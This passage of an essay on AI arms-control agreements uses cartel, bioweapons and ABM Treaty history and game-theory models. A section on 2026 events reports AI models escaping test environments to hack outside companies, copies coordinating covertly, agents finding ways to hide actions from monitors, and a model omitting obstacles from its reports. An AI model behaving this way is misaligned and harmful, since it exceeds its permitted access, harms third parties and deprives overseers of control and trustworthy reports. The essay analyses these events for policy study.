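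Weak enforcement explains the violation at least as well as rising value does. The convention provided for no routine inspections, and a state that suspected cheating could complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments had suspicions after Sverdlovsk, but they learned the programme's extent only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, 16 years after the expansion began. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, a state that expects to cheat undetected for 16 years complies only if its discount factor is at least 0.96, compared with 0.5 if its rival can respond after a year. Under those conditions, even a fairly patient government would have cheated if the weapons had never become more valuable.

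Soviet officials may also have believed that the United States was cheating. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If Soviet leaders believed these reports, they would have seen the expansion of their own programme as a response to American defection.

The United States had the same new technology and led in using it, but there is no good evidence that it restarted its offensive programme. President Nixon had ended the programme in 1969, partly because American nuclear weapons already deterred attack and biological weapons might help poorer states threaten a superpower. The same scientific advance therefore raised the apparent value of cheating far more in Moscow than in Washington. An AI breakthrough could have similarly unequal effects if one government already had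 other ways to get the security it wanted.

### The withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only small defences against long-range missiles and barred both from defending their whole territory. It was meant to leave each side able to retaliate, so that neither would strike first or need ever more missiles to get through the other's defences. Unlike the Soviet defection, the American one was open. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001 and left in June 2002, after the six months' notice that the treaty required.

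Missile defence had become technically easier by then. The American interceptors of the 1970s carried nuclear warheads, while those of the late 1990s were designed to destroy a warhead by hitting it. In controlled tests, the new system hit its target in three of its first five attempts. But in September 2000 President Clinton had declined to deploy the system because he was not confident enough that it would work, and only two more tests succeeded before President Bush announced the withdrawal.

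Hopes for missile defense had been higher in the 1980s, when President Reagan promised research into a shield against the whole Soviet arsenal. His administration interpreted the treaty more loosely to allow more testing, but it didn't withdraw. This suggests that the promise of better technology wasn't enough to end the agreement.

The threat had changed more than the technology. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. Weeks later North Korea fired a multi-stage rocket over Japan. Thousands of Soviet warheads would have overwhelmed a missile defence, but the same defence might stop a handful of North Korean ones, so the forbidden system became more useful even if it performed no better. Bush justified the withdrawal by citing the danger from terrorists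 and hostile smaller states, which the September 2001 attacks had made more vivid.

The expected punishment for withdrawing had also fallen. In the 1980s the Soviet Union could have answered American missile defences by building more warheads. Russia in 2001 was much poorer and was already reducing its arsenal. It responded to the withdrawal by abandoning START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never come into force, but only weeks earlier it had signed another agreement with the United States to cut warheads. A stronger reaction came in 2018, when President Putin presented new weapons designed to evade missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

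North Korea's missile programme and Russia's weakness explain the timing of the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty better than progress in interceptors does. The Bush administration might still have withdrawn if interceptors had worked no better in 2001 than in 1985, since several of its senior members had long opposed the treaty and wanted to test kinds of defence that it banned. Leaving would have been much harder to justify if North Korea had had no missile programme and Russia had still been able to compete in an arms race. Some technical progress was probably necessary, however, because few people would have accepted nuclear-armed interceptors again.

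Looser limits might have made the treaty last longer. Clinton's administration asked Russia for changes that would have permitted a limited defence based in Alaska, but Russia refused, like a cartel that won't lower its price in a boom. Bush, however, wanted more freedom than Clinton's changes would have given him.

In this example, the treaty's opportunity cost to Washington rose because countries outside it became more dangerous. This could have happened even if neither the United States nor Russia had become more dangerous, and two-party models omit it. An American–Chinese limit on AI could face the same pressure if a third country or a criminal group acquired strong hacking models and one party wanted better AI for defence.

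### Differences from an AI agreement

The railroad cartel had between three and five members, and the ABM Treaty had two for most of its life. An agreement between the United States and China would be about as small at first, but it would also have to restrain companies that compete with one another. New competitors broke up more cartels than cheating did, and falling training costs could bring new competitors into AI even if both governments complied. Like the older international cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's review, whose members could often negotiate openly, states have no court to enforce what they agree.

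The visibility of violations varied much more between these cases. In a lecture on the railroad cartel, Ellison explains that its manager could pay people to count the wagons leaving Chicago, but couldn't see the secret discounts that a railroad gave its customers. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. Biopreparat's biological laboratories looked like ordinary research institutes from outside. A large AI data centre is as hard to hide as a radar, but outsiders can't tell from a photograph what its chips are computing, just as they couldn't tell what Biopreparat was growing.

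No single defection could have decided the contest in any of these cases. A railroad that cheated gained some traffic until the others cut their rates, and the cartel usually recovered. Soviet biological weapons could not protect the country from nuclear retaliation, and the American interceptors of 2002 could not have stopped a Russian attack. The record of cartels is therefore most relevant to commercial AI, and to military AI as long as rivals can catch up. It includes no party that kept or broke an agreement while believing that a single successful breakout would leave its rivals unable to respond.

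## What AI companies and governments did as AI became more valuable

No treaty has yet limited how capable an AI model may be, so no government could have broken one. The closest evidence from AI itself is how companies and governments have treated their own promises and projects since 2023. AI became far more valuable over those years, and OpenAI's annualised revenue grew about eightfold from 2024 to late 2026. If restraint weakens as AI becomes more valuable, companies should have promised less and held back less over time. They did promise less, but they held back most in the second half of 2026, when they had the most to lose by stopping.

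### Weaker promises

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and sets safeguards for each. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

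In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

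Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate and relied more on published risk reports and safety plans. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

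Both companies justified the change by what their rivals might do, and neither cited the growing value of AI. In the earlier payoff terms, they were comparing S, the payoff from waiting while the other races, with R, the payoff when everyone races. A company willing to keep to a shared limit could have written the same exception, because it too would do badly by waiting alone. The revisions are therefore good evidence that companies won't promise to hold back alone, but much weaker evidence for the rising-cost prediction that a company would cheat on rivals who were also holding back.

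Rising value may still have played a part. As the market grows, a company that falls behind loses more, so the gap between R and S widens even if nobody mentions it.

### Political spending and the race with China

The industry has also spent more on politics. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group said it would oppose policies it thought would stifle innovation or help China overtake the United States.

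Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. That is a fifth of what Leading the Future had at its launch, so opponents of regulation had far more to spend, but the industry was not united. Political spending also doesn't measure how much a company wants to escape all limits, because companies that want one national standard have a reason to fight state laws whether or not they object to being regulated. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and by the end of November Brockman himself was proposing limits on how capable AI should become.

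These sums are also tiny next to AI revenue. OpenAI's lobbying in 2024 came to about 0.03% of its annualised revenue. A company could justify spending this much even if a regulation would cost it very little, so the growth in lobbying is a poor guide to how much more it expects to lose from regulation.

President Trump has given the same reason as the political funds for refusing to slow down. Kumari reports his argument that the United States must not lose its lead over China. In late September 2026, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump had opposed restrictions since he returned to office in January 2025, when he revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, so his position isn't evidence that restraint weakened as AI became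 more valuable.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The models also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

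METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated copies of the models had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the copies joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that its standards "must stay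 ahead of those risks" and that meeting those standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Other companies had similar incidents. According to KTVU, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Staff discovered the hacks by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test. In September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

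The same capabilities made the models both more valuable and more dangerous. A system that can find an unknown flaw and break into a well-defended company would be useful to a security firm or an intelligence agency, but it is also harder for its owner to contain. The incident made AI seem more dangerous at a time when it was worth more than ever.

### How much the companies gave up

The table lists the main steps that OpenAI and Anthropic took in the five months after the incident.

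| Step | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release (announced 18 August) | Two weeks | It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments and outside hacking tests (announced 31 August) | Several weeks for the training environments | It tightened its rules for tests |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models (from 20 September) | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
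| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (late September) | Never released | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic delays the first stage of training for its newest model (announced 30 November) | At least six weeks | Training is due to start in January |

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access for its most advanced models and resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two evaluators, METR and Redwood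 Research, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, about 7% of a year, and some of its work continued throughout. OpenAI also now slows its research in a less visible way, by running automated monitors over its advanced models' work. It estimates that the monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. If a laboratory monitored all of its research computing at that rate, Parrack's estimate of how computing power affects research speed implies that research would slow by about 9%, a loss of about 33 days of progress a year for as long as the monitoring continued. The actual figure is lower because the monitors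 don't cover everything, but a permanent slowdown could still outweigh an occasional pause.

Anthropic's six-week delay was long compared with the gaps between AI companies, but short compared with how much its own progress had sped up. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. But METR had estimated weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a year with six weeks removed still brings as much progress as 46 × 2 = 92 weeks at the old pace.

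OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a finished product. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released a replacement less than two months later, two days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The replacement was the first model OpenAI had released that met its "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning it could substantially help build better AI.

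The replacement did not clearly solve the problems that had delayed its predecessor. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Because this comparison is with GPT-6 Astra and not the version OpenAI withheld, the new version may still have been an improvement on the withheld one. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Competition may have shortened the delay, although the timing of the release could also be a coincidence.

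A company gives up less by holding back a release than by stopping training. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing the news site Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic employees described unreleased models that surpassed every released one in mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control. Some might never reach the public. A mathematician used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and the communities that maintain the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified it. A company that withholds a model loses sales but keeps much of the research value, including any help the model gives in building its successor. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove its risks.

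### Why they held back

OpenAI repeated its reasons in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, which says the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted Anthropic's delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

Self-interest is also a large part of the explanation. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company whose models break into other people's computers can lose customers and face lawsuits, and it can avoid much of that by fixing its own systems, whatever its competitors do. This resembles the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a party makes itself safer by taking precautions even if its rival keeps racing. It is very different from Tan's model, in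 which holding back alone achieves nothing.

Two states in an agreement would weigh different risks than companies do. A government running a secret military project has little to fear from lawsuits, and it can often hide an accident. The danger most likely to restrain it is a catastrophe that would reach its own population, but a rival's project could cause one just as easily. The pauses of 2026 therefore show that fear can outweigh a very large commercial cost, but some of that fear applies more to companies than to states.

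The effects of danger and value are also hard to separate because both rose at the same time. Suppose that each doubling of AI's value makes a company 10% less willing to pause, and that a serious incident makes it 40% more willing. If both happened in the same year, the company would look more cautious, and an observer might conclude that rising value had no effect on it. The record can rule out a simple version of the argument, in which more valuable AI always means less restraint, but it can't show how much more companies would have held back if AI had been worth less.

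Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported that their models had hacked outside organisations, but only OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to have paused training. Those two depend most heavily on selling AI models, so a pause should cost them a larger share of their income than it would cost Google or Meta. If commercial value were the main influence, they should have been the least willing to stop. However, they may also have had the most capable models and the most alarming results, and four companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

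Companies also took each of these steps unilaterally and could reverse them at any time. The longest was planned to last about six weeks, compared with five years in Plan A. In RAND's repeated model, an agreement becomes harder to keep as the decisive system gets closer, and Gan's response window shrinks over many months. An 11-day pause is too short for either effect to appear.

### Calls for a shared limit

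On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and finally governments would coordinate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the rival xAI, posted that "Dario is right". ANI reported both responses in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

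More than 1,100 employees also signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Many of them presumably owned shares or options whose value depended on continued progress, though signing would cost them money only if a slowdown followed. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model on its own over safety and security concerns.

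Amodei expects the last of his three steps to be by far the hardest. Although he wants a slowdown, he shares the rising-cost argument's concern. Kumari reports that he thinks a broad agreement to limit the pace of AI might fail because the incentive to defect could be enormous. An agreement would need strong verification, or it would have to be so limited that breaking it could not give one side an overwhelming military advantage. Governments might start by prohibiting certain dangerous uses or testing models for severe risks, and perhaps later limit how fast AI is allowed to improve itself.

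In his 30 November essay announcing Anthropic's delay, he calls for laws barring companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety improves to match. He still rejects a complete halt, which he describes as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

Hours later Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which can rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each threshold. This resembles the rising cap in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which makes safety research valuable to every party that complies.

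OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Shared rules would remove the disadvantage. In 2025 OpenAI wrote an exception that lets it do less if rivals do less, and in 2026 it proposed that everyone do more. Both therefore rest on the same reasoning, that a company should not be at a disadvantage because it alone is cautious.

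The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It also depends on a measurement that is not yet reliable. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code.

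Investors' reactions don't clearly show what restraint costs. World Journal noted that talk of slowing down hurt stock markets in September, but Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. We can't determine why from one day's trading, but investors evidently didn't think the announcement had made the company much less valuable. They may have expected a short delay to protect it from a costly accident, or hoped for rules that would slow its competitors too.

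### What governments agreed to

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

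The reported terms do not limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop one. A signatory that complies forgoes little, so it has little to gain by breaking the accord, however valuable AI becomes. If external auditors learn to check what companies are training, governments would find it easier to verify any later limit on capability or speed.

After the September summit, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" according to the American text and in November according to the Chinese one.

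On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a meeting of the National Committee on US-China Relations that the work had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Public accounts of that meeting don't make clear whether a session of the dialogue also took place that month.

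Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the result as an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. A promise to involve humans could put a country at a disadvantage if autonomous weapons proved much faster in battle, and the published accounts mention no way to check whether either side is keeping it.

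Neither government slowed its own AI development for the other. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China objected, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

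The new chip rules may reduce what China could gain by racing, but they also give it less reason to trust an American offer of mutual restraint. The two governments have so far agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither has accepted a limit that requires it to give up something valuable, so no one can yet observe whether having to give up more over time would lead them to break it.

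## Benefit-sharing as a way to offset the incentive to defect

Benefit-sharing offsets part of the opportunity cost of restraint by giving the parties to an agreement access to AI, income or technology in return for compliance. This raises the payoff from cooperating (C) and leaves the payoff from defecting (T) unchanged.

In the first prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, C = 3, R = 1), a benefit of 0.5 for complying cuts the temptation from 2 to 1.5. It also lowers the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.5 to 0.375, because the defector gains less at first and loses more afterwards.

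### What the proposals would share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that a country with advanced AI could share. It could provide resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and skilled staff. It could give access to finished systems, either on its own companies' servers or as models that anyone can download. It could also share some of the money, for example through a global development fund or shares in AI companies.

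Many supporters of benefit-sharing want to reduce poverty or give poorer countries more control over the technology they use. Dennis and colleagues also describe a strategic use, in which leading states offer benefits only to countries that follow safety rules. Benefit-sharing gives a country a new reason to comply only when it is conditional in this way.

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a large part of any profits so big that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The donations would benefit humanity broadly. Although recipients would not have to do anything in return, such a clause could still weaken a race by making victory worth less. In the example from RAND's model, winning is worth 180 and coming second is worth 20, but a country holds back only if the gap is at most 100. If the winner had to give a sixth of its prize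 to the loser, the two would get 150 and 50, which would narrow the gap to 100. If none of the money reached the loser, the winner would have to give away a third to narrow the gap by the same amount.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies that would regulate AI at home, stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and share the benefits of AI with countries that accept the same rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The plan is aimed mainly at countries that might otherwise host unregulated developers. It could keep newcomers out of the race, which matters because newcomers broke up more cartels than cheating did. However, it would not by itself restrain China.

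Joint laboratories would offer a rival more. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a laboratory under an international treaty, with a mechanism for distributing the benefits of its research among member states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would develop or buy AI systems and give underserved countries access to them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals in which only the joint laboratory could train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Under these proposals, each member would give up its own frontier programme for a share in the joint one.

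### Permission for safe uses

An agreement can also reduce what the parties give up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI, and the treaty makes exceptions for safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Countries reluctant to join might receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

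Nobody has to pay for these exceptions, so the parties don't depend on anyone's promise to keep paying. The exceptions can also become more valuable over time. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the temptation starts at 2 and grows by 20% a year under a strict freeze, so that it exceeds the expected loss L by the eighth anniversary. If new uses of permitted AI add 0.25 a year to the value of complying, and the value of breaking out grows as before, the temptation doesn't exceed L until the sixteenth. This only delays the failure, because fixed yearly additions eventually fall behind compound growth.

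However, wide exceptions let a country earn money from permitted AI, so it will keep buying chips, which it could divert to a secret project. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, if computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the last date on which the pause can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Scher and colleagues want to keep large groups of chips in monitored facilities and develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips, which would allow more safe uses with fewer inspections.

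Better training methods create a similar problem, because they make models at the permitted limit more capable each year. This makes complying more valuable, but it may also bring permitted models closer to the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. The parties could lower the limit in response, but that would reduce the benefits for everyone who had complied.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 version of the proposal that it would still mean forgoing useful capabilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. The exceptions protect commercial value much better than they protect military advantage.

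### Four conditions

Whether the benefit is a payment, a technology or a share in a laboratory, it offsets the incentive to defect only if:

1. a party loses the benefit when it defects;
2. the benefit keeps up with the temptation;
3. the recipient believes that the payer will keep its promise;
4. the shared technology does not make a breakout much easier.

Many proposals do not easily meet the first condition. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit-sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway, and several of the best-known chatbots are already available in most countries. If a country can buy the same service whether or not it complies, offering that service gives it no reason to comply. Even if American companies cut it off, it might turn to a Chinese model only a few months behind.

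The form of the benefit largely determines how well it meets the first, second and fourth conditions.

| Form of benefit | Can the provider stop it? | Does it grow with AI's value? | Does it help a breakout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI profits | Yes | Yes, if it is a percentage | A little, since money buys chips |
| Use of AI on the provider's servers | Yes, at once | Yes, if the provider updates the models | Somewhat, since it can speed up research |
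| AI chips | Not after delivery, unless they contain a lock | Only if deliveries continue | Yes |
| Downloadable models | No | No | Yes |

The first and third conditions are in tension. A benefit deters cheating if the provider can stop it immediately, but the provider could then also stop it during a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Dennis and colleagues add that powerful states could use this dependence to force unrelated concessions from weaker ones. The American chip restrictions of November 2026 have already given China a reason for doubt.

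Joint research is hard to reconcile with the fourth condition. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the risk that joint work on AI safety could advance capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. A joint frontier laboratory would presumably be riskier, because its staff would learn the newest training methods and could take them home. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes choosing staff partly through security checks. These checks might keep out a spy, but they would not prevent a government from recalling its scientists when it left the agreement.

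### How large the benefit must be

Gan's model of a monitored pause can give a rough idea of the size. If the prize, Z, is 8 instead of 4, the critical response window rises from 6.89 months to 8.91, and the pause can hold only until about month 11. Suppose that each country also receives a benefit *b* for complying. Each is then less tempted to break out and will pay more for monitoring. The critical window in months becomes:

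*w* = 27 × ln(4.2/(2.1 + *b*)) / (2.1 + *b*)

A benefit of about 0.22 for each country brings the window back to 6.89 months, so the pause can again last until month 18.9. Without monitoring, the benefit would have to match the whole temptation of 2.1, nearly ten times as much.

The table gives the benefit each country needs for other prizes. In the less dangerous race, governments put the chance of catastrophe at 12% if one country advances and 15% if both do, instead of 20% and 40%. (All the benefit calculations here add a term to Gan's formulas and do not appear in the paper.)

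| Prize, Z | Dangerous race, with monitoring | Dangerous race, no monitoring | Less dangerous race, with monitoring | Less dangerous race, no monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 2.1 | 1.28 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 4.9 | 2.17 | 6.3 |

When both governments think a race would be very dangerous, monitoring keeps the benefit needed to prevent defection small, even if the prize for winning is large. When they are less afraid, the benefit has to rise almost as fast as the prize. Benefit-sharing therefore has to offer the most to governments that don't already want the agreement.

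These figures assume that a country that breaks out gets no benefit. In practice, the others would keep paying until they discovered the breakout. If a successful cheater collects the whole benefit, each country needs a benefit of 0.34 instead of 0.22 when the prize is 8. Without monitoring, no benefit would then be large enough, because it would add as much to T as to C. Benefit-sharing can therefore reduce the monitoring an agreement needs, but some monitoring is still necessary.

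Shared technology that would also help the follower break out of the agreement has to provide a larger benefit to offset the added incentive to defect. By Gan's estimate, cutting the follower's research speed by 10% lengthens its catch-up time by about 0.6 months. If the shared technology instead made the follower's research 10% faster, the catch-up time would presumably shrink by about as much, and the necessary benefit would rise from 0.22 to roughly 0.3.

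### Why equal rivals cannot simply pay each other

Someone has to provide the 0.22. If two equal countries each transfer 0.22 to the other, the transfers cancel out. If only one does, its value of complying falls from 4.3 to 4.08 and defecting becomes more tempting. If the two also have the same response window, the critical window rises from 8.9 months to about 11.5, because complying must still be worthwhile for the country that now gains less from the agreement.

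Two equal rivals can both gain only if the agreement creates value that neither would otherwise have. They might work together on medicines, or each trade away things that the other values more. In Gan's model, they could also match each other's safety research. With a prize of 8, the reduction in risk is worth 0.16 to each country, nearly three-quarters of the benefit they need. In the baseline example, a commitment to match research makes the agreement last longer unless checking that research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

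One-way payments can help when the parties are unequal. If the leader would win 55% of the control in an open race, the follower has less to gain from a pause, and the pause can hold only until month 10.8. An outside source could restore the original date of month 18.9 by giving the follower a benefit of about 0.12. If the leader paid instead, the amount would rise to about 0.2, because paying reduces what the leader is willing to spend on monitoring. The leader can make this payment because it gains more from the pause and because, in this example, the follower has a full 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.

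The United States would be the obvious payer in an agreement with China, since American companies earn most of the money from AI. But its incentive to leave probably also grows faster than China's, and paying China would give the United States even more reason to leave. China might have to contribute instead, for example by opening its market to American AI services or guaranteeing supplies of rare earths.

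### Holding back part of the payment

The timing of a benefit can matter as much as its size. When an agreement has a fixed end date, the expectation of defection in the last year can give each party a reason to defect the year before, and so on back to the start. *An efficient payment scheme for sustaining cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2025) shows how delayed payments can prevent this. Two players agree beforehand to pool what they earn by cooperating and to pay it out on a schedule that makes defection unprofitable at every stage.

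In the example, the game lasts 15 stages. Each player earns 7 per stage if both cooperate and 3 if neither does, while a player who defects alone gets 10. A player therefore has to receive 10 to cooperate in the last stage. The players save the extra 3 from the stage before, so each receives 7 in the first 13 stages, 4 in the fourteenth and 10 in the fifteenth. Each player's total is 105, the same as if they had received 7 in every stage.

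Even in stage 14, when a player receives only 4 points, staying is better than defecting. Staying brings 14 points in total, while defecting brings 10 in that stage and 3 afterwards, or 13. Moving 3 points out of 105 is enough to keep the whole agreement from unravelling, provided that a defection ends cooperation for good. If the players resume cooperation after a period of punishment, the scheme needs at least six stages instead of two.

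The payoffs in this model are constant, but a similar schedule can handle some growth in the temptation to defect. If a lone defector could get 40 in the last year instead of 10, the fund would have to save 33 for each party over the first 14 years, or about 2.4 a year. This is feasible because cooperation earns each party 4 a year more than racing. The most each could save without falling below what it would have earned by racing is 56, which covers a final-year payoff from defecting of up to 63. To cover a larger payoff, the parties would have to accept less than they could get by racing for most of the agreement's life.

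The parties would also need to trust whoever held the savings, which would be largest just before the schedule ended. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so China would be wary of a fund in a Western bank. A schedule can provide technology instead of money, such as access to a better shared model after each year of verified compliance. That avoids a large fund, but the recipient still has to trust the provider to release the next model.

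### The Montreal Protocol

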